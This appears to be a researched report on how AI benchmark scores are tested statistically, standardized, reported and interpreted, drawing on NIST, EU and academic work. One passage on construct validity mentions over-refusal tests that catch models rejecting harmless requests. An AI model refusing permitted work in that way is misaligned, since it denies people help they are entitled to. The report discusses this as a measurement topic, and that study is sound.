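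Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentage is uncertain because most papers had a single main reviewer, and when the team had 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement across all questions was only moderate (average kappa 0.52). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at the conferences it covered.

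*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% to 28.0% between 2022 and 2024. Evaluation software may be part of the reason. Arawjo notes that two popular commercial tools, Weave and promptfoo, do not calculate uncertainty, and that Arawjo's own earlier tool drew bar charts without error bars.

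In 2026, when AI companies add error bars to their charts, the bars usually describe each model's score separately and not the gap between two models. Some research papers test the gap directly. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), which compares ways of judging radiology reports, uses paired tests with a Holm correction. It finds clear differences between weak and strong methods but warns against ranking the best ones by small gaps.

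### The probability that one model is better

People who compare models usually want to know how likely it is that model A is better than model B. A p-value does not measure this probability, but Bayesian methods can estimate it. Bowyer and colleagues do so by extending their Bayesian method for single scores, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They draw thousands of plausible accuracies for each model and count how often A's is higher.

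For scores of 158 and 150 out of 198, the unpaired version gives a probability of about 83% that A is better. A simple paired version gives about 92%. It uses only the 32 questions that exactly one model answered correctly, and it starts by assuming that every possible split of those questions between the models is equally likely. A probability of 92% could be enough for a company that must choose between two equally expensive models today, since it loses little if it is wrong. It is weak support for a public statement that A is better, because about one in twelve such statements would be false even if the starting assumption were right.

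A common objection is that the result depends on the starting assumption. Someone who expects most new models to differ only slightly from their rivals would trust A's lead less. Bowyer and colleagues reply that their assumption favors neither model. In their simulations, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones even when the assumption was wrong, and they did much better on small paired tests. Larger tests may need a different method, since Arawjo found that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong answers performed worse above about 125 items.

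### Significant gaps that may not matter

On a test as long as MMLU, a gap of about half a point between two models that score around 89% could be statistically significant in a paired comparison. Few users would notice such a gap, and a different prompt could easily change the scores by more. A p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, so a tiny gap on a very long test can produce a very small p-value. A confidence interval is more useful here because it shows how large the true gap could be.

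A tester can also decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter and run an equivalence test. Suppose a buyer would ignore any difference below 3 points. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies between −3 and 3 points. (This is the same as the usual procedure of running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) For A and B, the interval runs from −0.6 to 8.7 points, which shows neither a difference nor equivalence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, with limits fixed in advance, to check whether a model's behavior has changed. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference detected is a false alarm.

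A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to rely on. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, reports a difference between two tools with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.035. The interval excludes zero by only 0.001, and the results of models accessed online changed by more than that between two rounds of data collection, so repeating the test a few weeks later could have shown no significant difference.

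Training adds another source of variation. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that scores on some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, have little statistical noise but differ noticeably between versions of a model saved at different points in training. A paired test can show that one saved version beats another, but finding out which training method is better requires comparing several versions from each.

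## Shared standards for running and reporting benchmarks

A significance test can't make scores from different set-ups comparable, and published comparisons often mix such scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open models. In 8 of the reports, the developers reran the competing models under one set-up, and in 22 they copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports.

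Copying scores would do no harm if everyone ran and marked tests in the same way. A standard that achieved this would have to fix four things:

- **Test version:** the items, the answer key, and any division into items for tuning and items for the final score.
- **Protocol:** the prompt, the settings, the token limit, the tools or scaffold, and the number of attempts per item.
- **Marking rule:** what counts as a correct answer, what happens when the harness finds no answer, and how the marks combine into a score.
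- **Reporting:** which of these details the tester publishes with the score, and how uncertain the score is.

Standardizing the first three would make scores comparable, and standardizing the fourth would let readers check whether two scores are comparable when testers have made different choices. No existing standard sets all four, and most of the guidance is voluntary.

### Guidance from NIST

NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST published on January 30, 2026, covers benchmarks that a program can run and score automatically. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is meant mainly for technical staff and has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The third part includes guidance on statistical analysis and uncertainty. A separate document, NIST AI 800-3, presents further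 statistical methods.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's individual practices. NIST wants testers to design a protocol that allows meaningful comparisons, reflects real use and controls costs. It also wants them to document their settings, consider publishing results for each item, and qualify their claims. NIST describes releasing full transcripts of models' work as an emerging practice.

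The Princeton researchers supported this structure but argued that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks. The draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times.

They also warned that wrong answer keys can distort some measures more than they distort accuracy. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, the customer-service test, nearly all agents scored better at predicting their own success.

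The comment period for the draft ended on March 31, 2026. NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the list doesn't mention the January draft by name either. Even a final version would not be binding. The center that wrote the draft has since been renamed, and its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its standards and its agreements with developers as voluntary.

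Government purchasing could give such guidance more force. The center has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI during procurement. A purchasing agency wouldn't need a new law to require bidders to follow a particular protocol.

### The international network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the network's first list of agreed practices and open questions in February. The network completed a fuller document in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

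That document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. Under its guidance, testers should always use the same criteria and graders for every model so that marking is comparable. They may vary prompts and settings when the purpose is to find out what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities.

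This distinction is sensible, but following the advice does not ensure that different testers' scores are comparable. Suppose one tester accepts only a letter as an answer and another also accepts the wording of an option. Both follow the advice, because each treats all models alike. Making their scores comparable would require a specific marking rule for each benchmark, which the network does not provide.

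The guidance on running tests is more concrete. The network asks testers to:

- label each version of an evaluation, with a new main number for major design changes and smaller numbers for additions and bug fixes;
- record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings;
- keep complete logs of the model's work and of any LLM grader's judgments;
- check LLM graders against human marks on a representative sample;
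- report results with standard errors or intervals.

It also advises testers to check early results against published scores and investigate large differences. This can reveal a faulty set-up, but it could bias the results if testers stop looking for faults as soon as their score agrees with the developer's.

The network excluded agent tests from the document, although many of the practices apply to them too. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides for the additional problems of scaffolds and isolated test environments. Leaving out agent tests is a serious omission for anyone comparing coding agents, since scaffolds can change scores so much. The network also excluded the interpretation of results, so a tester who follows its advice will publish an interval for each score but will get no guidance on deciding whether one model beats another.

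### The EU's code and formal standards

The EU comes closest to binding requirements. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose a systemic risk. According to the network, an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to have three properties:

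- Internal validity, which means that the result is sound for the conditions of the test and does not come from a fault in the method.
- External validity, which means that the result also holds under real-world conditions.
- Reproducibility, which means that another tester can repeat the evaluation and get a consistent result.

Two companies could meet all three requirements while using different prompts, token limits and scaffolds. Their scores might then each be sound and reproducible but not comparable. The requirements make sense for a regulator who has to judge whether one model is dangerous, because that does not require ranking it against other models.

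The international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, from 2022, defines terms such as reliability and robustness, and NIST uses its vocabulary. Agreed terms are useful, but a tester still has to choose which prompt to send. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards in support of the AI Act. The request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not include a common way of running tests like GPQA-Diamond.

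### Why a shared harness is not a shared protocol

Benchmark makers could settle many of these questions by releasing a complete, easy-to-run version of their test, but most have not. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found large differences in quality. Most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to replicate. The paper also provides a checklist of minimum requirements for new benchmarks.

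Public harnesses such as lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect partly fill this gap, because they include ready-made versions of many benchmarks. Using one saves work and avoids some programming mistakes. But more than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and they don't all calculate scores the same way.

Testers who use the same harness can still choose different settings. One could run GPQA-Diamond in Inspect at low reasoning effort with one attempt per question, while another uses high effort and averages ten attempts. If both reported only that they used Inspect, readers wouldn't know that the settings differed.

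The test itself can also change without anyone intending it. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the marks on individual items with HELM's official records. Most of the marks agreed, but there were some revealing exceptions:

- On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had no items in common, even though they used the same HELM recipe. The data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different examples.
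- On a reasoning test, the official records contained empty answers from the Pythia models, which had earned zero. In the new run, the models did answer and earned low scores above zero. The cause was probably a fault in how the models had been served.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed. Random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest.

A shared protocol therefore has to specify every setting and the versions of the harness, data and supporting software. Testers should also save the items they used. Batzner and colleagues needed that record to discover that the two product-matching scores came from different items.

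### Testing on hidden data

NIST started its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program on July 27, 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because NIST runs the tests itself, the program could standardize the test, the protocol and the scoring together. It uses test data that developers have not seen. Developers can submit models voluntarily, and researchers can contribute datasets and have NIST test leading models on them.

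According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the program starts with models that handle both images and text. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and NIST plans to add language tasks later. The program will expand in four phases, starting with a small number of outside models and tasks. NIST has warned against assuming that early results will predict performance in other uses.

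Hidden data makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. Independent researchers found the errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. NIST could reduce this problem by letting outside experts review a sample in confidence and publishing the error rate they find. The questions may also become less secret as they are used. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the questions to those servers, so NIST would have to rely partly on the developer's promise not to keep them.

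### A common format for results

Batzner and colleagues addressed reporting with Every Eval Ever, a standard file format and public database for benchmark results. It includes programs that convert results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, which settings they used, and what the score means. It can also include the model's answer to each item. Contributors may leave fields blank, and the database keeps conflicting results side by side.

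By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 reporting formats. The table shows how often some of the fields had an entry, counting each format equally:

| Information | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Which measure the score uses | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform serving the model | 27% |
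| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

The serving platform is known for only 2% of results when every result counts equally, because formats that supply many results tend to omit it. The missing information matters for open models, whose scores can fall sharply when a company serves them badly.

The name of a measure can be ambiguous too. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better:

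perplexity = e^(L ÷ N)

*L* is the model's total prediction error on the text, and *N* is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. From the same Llama-2-7B predictions, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who didn't know the units differed would think the numbers came from two models, one much better than the other.

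Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined these records with information about benchmarks and models. They counted a result as missing basic information if it lacked the temperature or token limit or, for agents, the harness, evaluation plan or run limits. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. Both the developer and an outside tester had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers none.

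These figures describe only what reached the database. Some of the missing settings may be in a paper's appendix or a developer's release notes, where the conversion programs didn't find them. A reader comparing two scores would still have to search for those settings and might not find them.

Independent repetition was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

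### A minimum report for one score

Researchers have proposed many checklists for reporting such details. *Frontier Lag* (2026) presents one called VERSIO-AI, for studies that test off-the-shelf models, and discusses others with 8, 19 and 32 items for neighboring fields. Long forms tend to fail, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues note that few people have adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand. A shorter report that a harness could mostly complete automatically has a better chance of being adopted.

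The next table shows what such a report might contain, with an invented score for model X on an invented test of timetable questions:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | TimetableQA version 1.2, all 200 final items |
| Known faults | 3 items with disputed keys, included in the score |
| Model | Model X, version of November 3, 2026 |
| Access | The developer's own service, on November 10, 2026 |
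| Tester | A university team, with no funding from the developer |
| Harness | Inspect, with the version number and the code published |
| Prompt | Full text published, no worked examples; best of 3 prompts tried on 50 separate items |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, limit of 32,000 tokens, no tools |
| Attempts | 4 per item, averaged |
| Marking | Letter after "Answer:" on the last line; no letter counts as wrong (6 of 800 answers) |
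| Failed requests | 9, all successful on a second try |
| Score | 76.0% (608 of 800 answers) |
| 95% interval | 71.0% to 81.0% for similar questions, calculated from the 200 item averages |
| Item results | Published file with each item's number and its 4 marks |

A reader can use this report to work out how much some of the choices could affect the score. The three disputed keys could change it by at most 1.5 points, and the six answers without a letter by at most 0.75. If another model scored 81% on version 1.1 with a calculator, the reader would see that the test version and the tools differed. If another team tested model Y with the same set-up, the item file would allow a paired comparison.

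For an agent, the report should also list the scaffold and its version, the available tools, any internet access, the machine's resources and the time limit. For knowledge extraction, the marking entry should state the matching rule and averaging method, such as "strict matching, micro-averaged F1".

### Getting developers to agree on methods

Developers sometimes change their own methods between models. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged 5 attempts per task for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7, and it turned reasoning on with Opus 4.6. Averaging more attempts mainly makes a score more stable, but turning reasoning on can raise it. A chart of the three models' scores therefore reflects changes in the method as well as in the models.

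A 2026 proposal would have independent organizations run all the benchmarks that companies report when they release a model. Each company would give the testers access at least a week before release, and the testers would commit to publishing the results. If a company preferred its own scaffold, the testers would run the model with both that scaffold and a standard one and report both scores. Until such organizations exist, the companies would agree on shared methods for public benchmarks, use them to test current and older models, and publish the results in a joint report.

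The cost would depend on which tests the companies chose. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results stored in Every Eval Ever would cost up to $370,000. That estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which are much more expensive and would make up most of a joint report today. Large developers could probably afford it, given that OpenAI reportedly spent a similar amount on one high score. Small outside testers would find it harder, and the international network has not settled which practices they should prioritize.

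Competition may be a bigger obstacle. A developer can now choose the set-up that suits its model, and a shared protocol would remove that advantage. The first company to join might also publish lower scores than rivals that still chose their own conditions. But it could advertise its scores as independently measured, and large customers could ask its competitors for the same. Carmakers at first attacked Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program that began in 1997, but later took part because good ratings helped sell cars.

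Keeping test items secret would limit a joint report's contents but could still allow a fair comparison. The testers could publish each model's score on every item, identifying the items only by number. Readers could then run a paired test, although they couldn't check the answer key.

A standard tied to a particular benchmark could also be out of date before it was finished. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after less than five months, while NIST's draft still had no known final version after ten. Rules for labeling versions, recording settings and publishing item results would last longer, because they apply equally well to new benchmarks. Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly, but it documents the changes and warns people not to compare ratings from different periods.

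### Whether fixed protocols are fair

The main objection to a fixed protocol is that it can favor some models, as HELM's prompt favored those that reason without being prompted to. If one company's engineers helped write the protocol, that company's competitors would have good reason to distrust it.

Letting each tester find the best prompt for each model leaves fewer items for the final score. The network warns testers not to tune prompts on the items they use for that score. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. On GPQA-Diamond, that would leave about 40 to 60 questions for the final test. At a score of 80%, the standard error would be 5 to 6 points, compared with 2.8 for the full test. The network adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so testers with a large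 test could keep far more of it for the final score.

If each tester divided the items differently, their final scores would come from different questions. A standard could prevent this by fixing one division for everyone. It could also give each model the same number of prompt attempts, so that a well-funded developer could not get a higher score just by trying more prompts.

A second objection is that developers would tune their models to a fixed protocol. They could train a model on the protocol's exact prompt format and raise its score without making it more useful. Keeping the test items secret would not prevent this, because the format would still be public. Testers could reduce the gain by averaging results over several prompts with the same meaning, or by changing the wording with each version of the test. Developers already tune their models to popular benchmarks, so abandoning fixed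 protocols would not remove the problem, and it would make the effect harder to measure because each developer would also be using a different set-up.

Some organizations don't need comparable scores. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for building tests around an organization's own goals. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can summarize its patient records should test the model on those records, with the prompts its staff will use. The result may be more useful to the hospital than a standard benchmark score, but other hospitals could not compare their own results with it.

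A standard for public model comparisons could require two scores for each model, one under a fixed protocol and one under the developer's preferred conditions. Both scores would use the same items and marking rule. If the models rank differently under the two conditions, readers will know that the ranking depends on the set-up.

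## How far benchmark comparisons can be trusted as evidence of progress

Researchers who accept that benchmarks have these faults still disagree about what comparisons can show. In Epoch AI's staff discussion *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed*, one participant suggests that benchmarks may reveal less about models than they used to, while another is tempted to call this a golden age of benchmarking. Some researchers hold that rankings and long-run trends are much more reliable than individual scores. Others argue that many tests do not measure the ability they are named after, in which case even a stable ranking may reflect something else.

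### Why rankings may hold when scores do not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends rankings. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview in Quanta Magazine, he describes today's benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers went against statisticians' advice by putting test sets online and competing on them for years, and the field still advanced.

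Hardt lists the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that developers tune models to the test, in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and an essay about it for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the essay, Hardt accepts all these criticisms but argues that benchmarks worked because they ranked models correctly, even though the scores meant little outside the tests.

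The evidence that model rankings carry over between datasets comes mainly from image recognition. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, yet it ranks popular models in largely the same order as the much bigger ImageNet. ImageNet's ranking also carries over to many other datasets. As a harder test, researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy did not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

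*SHELF* (2026) found something similar for 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. When scored on how well they identified the subjects of texts, the models ranked almost identically on two real collections (a correlation of 0.958). Their ranking on an artificial collection was similar but matched less closely.

Hardt does not claim that language-model leaderboards are as stable. One reason is that they often combine many tests, and a combined ranking can depend on which other models are in it. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place on three tests, and two weak models, C and D, join A and B:

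| Test | Order with two models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

When only models A and B are ranked, A leads with an average place of 1.33 across the tests, against 1.67 for B. Adding models C and D changes A's average to 2.00 and leaves B's at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. Averaging scores instead of places avoids this reversal, but it gives the most weight to the tests with the widest spread of scores.

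### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt's other reason is that nobody outside a developer knows how well its model has been prepared for a test. A score is also doubtful if the model was trained on the test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a different problem, which they do not consider malpractice. A developer can train a model on the kind of task a test contains, such as four-option exam questions, without using any of the test's items. The model may then outscore a more capable one that has had less practice.

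Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on the same examples for each benchmark. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.52 between benchmarks before this training and 0.76 afterwards. This means the share of model pairs that changed order from one benchmark to another fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

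The extra training could have created this agreement, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted new text before that training. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, this measure correlated well with the later rankings (an average tau of 0.78). That is good evidence that the shared ranking reflects something the models already had.

The result is weaker evidence about the best models. The models tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and models that differ so much in size are fairly easy to rank. Many companies also don't let outsiders train their models freely. People who will use a model as released need to know how it performs without extra training.

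Differences in preparation can also produce large gaps. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further. In published results, these versions led the original by an average of 27%. They then trained every model in two stages, first on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second stage, a model earned a reward when its answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts. The average lead almost disappeared, although models that had learned from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

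Models trained on the benchmark's own questions did about equally well on questions held out of training, which suggests that they had not simply memorized the answers. The 27% figure is less certain, because the original scores came from different papers and differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

Preparing all models equally before a test could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyzes benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing its strategy alone. If testers tuned every model before the test, there would be one equilibrium under mild conditions, in which the benchmark would rank models by their underlying quality.

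### Whether tests measure what they name

Two tests can rank models similarly without measuring the same thing. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared how 29 models ranked on tests originally written in languages such as Swedish and on translations of MMLU. On three of the original-language tests, the top five models were the same as on the translation, and the rank correlation (tau) was 0.87 to 0.89. The paper warns that strong models tend to do well on many tests, so this agreement may reflect general strength rather than show that a translated test can replace an original one.

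Social scientists use two checks to find out whether a test measures what it is supposed to:

- **Convergent validity:** its results agree strongly with those of other tests of the same concept.
- **Discriminant validity:** its results agree less strongly with those of tests of different concepts.

A test of timetable arithmetic, for example, should rank models much as another arithmetic test does, and less like a test of chemistry.

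Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted both checks to language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 test four capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 test seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks because the models scored too close together and four because answer formatting had distorted the rankings. They then calculated how closely each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks agreed in ranking the models.

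Tests labelled as measuring the same capability agreed fairly well with each other, but they often agreed just as well with tests of other capabilities. On pairs of knowledge and reasoning tests, a single ability estimate per model predicted which items the model would get right about as well as a separate estimate for each test. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence that one model is better at reasoning while another knows more.

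Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly on how to rank models. Among bias tests, for example, the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. Tests with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as sharing a concept. Tests marked by LLM graders formed a particularly clear group. This may be because the graders favor the same models on every test, or because writing free answers requires skills that multiple choice does not.

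BBQ is called a test of social bias, but that name can mislead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (Lin, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on research by Stanford's Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, explains that a model looks unbiased if it recognizes the trick and biased if it doesn't, whether or not it is actually biased.

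The 56-benchmark study, which Koyejo and Truong also co-authored, supports this explanation. The average correlation of BBQ's accuracy ranking was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. According to Lin's report, translating an English safety test can also make it unreliable, because a model's safeguards may fail in the other language.

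Some tests produced the expected pattern of scores. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that reject harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on these, as one would expect if the two kinds of test measure different things.

The study can't show why two tests agree or disagree. Weak agreement between bias tests may mean that the tests are poor or that "bias" covers several different problems. Bean and colleagues found unclear definitions in many of the benchmarks they reviewed, so it is often hard to know what a test should agree with. Strong agreement doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability, either. Among children aged six to twelve, the older ones would do better at both reading and arithmetic, although the skills are different. Larger models trained on more data may likewise improve at many things together, and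 Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability.

### Equal scores and different answers

Two models can also get the same score on a test by answering different questions correctly. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used saved answers to MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions) and a version of GPQA (448 questions). Models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of GPQA questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the ranges narrowed to 16% to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA.

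The highest disagreement rates are unsurprising, because two weak models that frequently guess will often choose different options. The rates for stronger models are more informative. If two models each answered 70% of the questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of the questions. Strong models disagree less than that, so they probably share many mistakes, but they are still far from interchangeable.

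Yang and Wang argue that the disagreements are systematic because the prompts were fixed and the models always chose their most probable answer. This goes a little too far, because a model that gives B a slightly higher probability than C will choose B every time in such a test, but could switch to C after a small change in the prompt. Some of the disagreements may therefore reflect near-ties rather than lasting differences in the models' knowledge.

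The differences matter when researchers use a model to label data. Yang and Wang simulated a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects, with a true effect of 1.0 on the study's scale. Three imaginary annotators labeled the patients' records:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
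| Mostly missed side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two most accurate annotators had almost the same score, but one made the drug look much safer than the other did. Both gave worse estimates than the least accurate annotator.

Yang and Wang found similar differences in real data. In a trial with 5,494 pupils, scores from human raters showed that a literacy program improved writing by 0.44 on a standard scale. When eight language models scored the essays instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human raters did not give the closest estimate. In a second study, about how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, some models reversed the original finding. The eight essay-scoring models differed a lot in size and had not been matched on benchmark scores, so the trial does not isolate the effect of choosing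 between models with equal scores. It still shows that researchers should check a model's errors on their own study's data, whatever its benchmark score.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Combined indices try to get around the weaknesses of single tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve as item response theory, but it applies the curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

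expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the available scores. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and α is 1 for both:

| Model's capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
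| 1 (old model) | 73% | 12% |
| 3 (middle model) | 95% | 50% |
| 5 (new model) | 99% | 88% |

The index can compare the old and new models even if the old one was run only on the easy test and the new one only on the hard test. The middle model was run on both, and its scores show how much harder the second test is. In practice, many models need overlapping results, because the program also has to estimate α. Overlapping results let the index track progress over several years, even as individual benchmarks become saturated and drop out of use.

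The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability and that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model of the same capability. The first assumption is roughly right. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores for models tested as released, and 86% after equal preparation. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, ability estimated in a similar way rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. But an index discards the remaining variation, which may matter most to a buyer. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at extracting facts can have the same index value as one with the opposite strengths.

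Combining tests reduces errors that differ from test to test, such as an unlucky selection of questions or a prompt that happens to suit one model. If ten tests have independent errors of equal size, the error in their average is about a third of the error in a single test. Wrong answer keys that lower all scores equally do little harm, because the formula mostly treats them as extra difficulty.

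Combining many benchmarks into one index does not remove errors that recur across them. If a developer uses a specially tuned scaffold on every coding benchmark, or trains its model heavily on exam questions, the index will overstate the model's capability no matter how many such tests it includes. An index built mostly from mathematics and coding tests also measures mostly mathematics and coding. Developers may publish only their best results, in which case the missing scores bias the index.

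The units are partly a matter of choice. The expected scores stay the same if 10 is added to every *C* and every *D*, or if they are all doubled and α is halved. Gains of 10 points in each of two years are therefore equal progress only as the formula defines it, and the models' usefulness may not have grown equally in both years.

### How much evidence a claim needs

A claim that models have improved greatly over two or more years can hold despite many of these faults. In 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks, and in September 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer set leaves out many unclear tasks, scaffolds have improved, and some models had seen solutions in training. But changing the scaffold moved one model's score by about 30 points, and even with the other faults, a rise of 95 points is hard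 to explain without a large improvement in the models. Similar gains on other tests, especially ones written after the models were trained, strengthen the conclusion. Rerunning the old models under current conditions would show more precisely how much of the gain came from the models.

A two-point lead this month needs much better evidence: identical test conditions, a sound answer key and a paired test on the item results. Hardt's argument about rankings gives such a lead little support. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested as released had an average tau of 0.52 between benchmarks, so about 76% of pairs kept their order from one benchmark to another. The pairs tested included many in which one model was far larger than the other, so two models only two points apart would probably keep their order less often.

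Claims about ability outside the test need a different kind of evidence than a larger lead or a longer test can provide. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, criticize claims of general reasoning that rest on narrow tests, such as sets of graduate-level exam questions. In their policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), they ask what someone is claiming, what the test covered, and whether the two match.

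A score of 90% on GPQA, for example, directly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that the model reasons well about science in general, a developer would also need good results on other kinds of scientific problems, including some without answer options, and evidence that the model was not just recalling facts. A claim that the model can help run a laboratory would require trials in laboratories, where someone has to choose the question and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.
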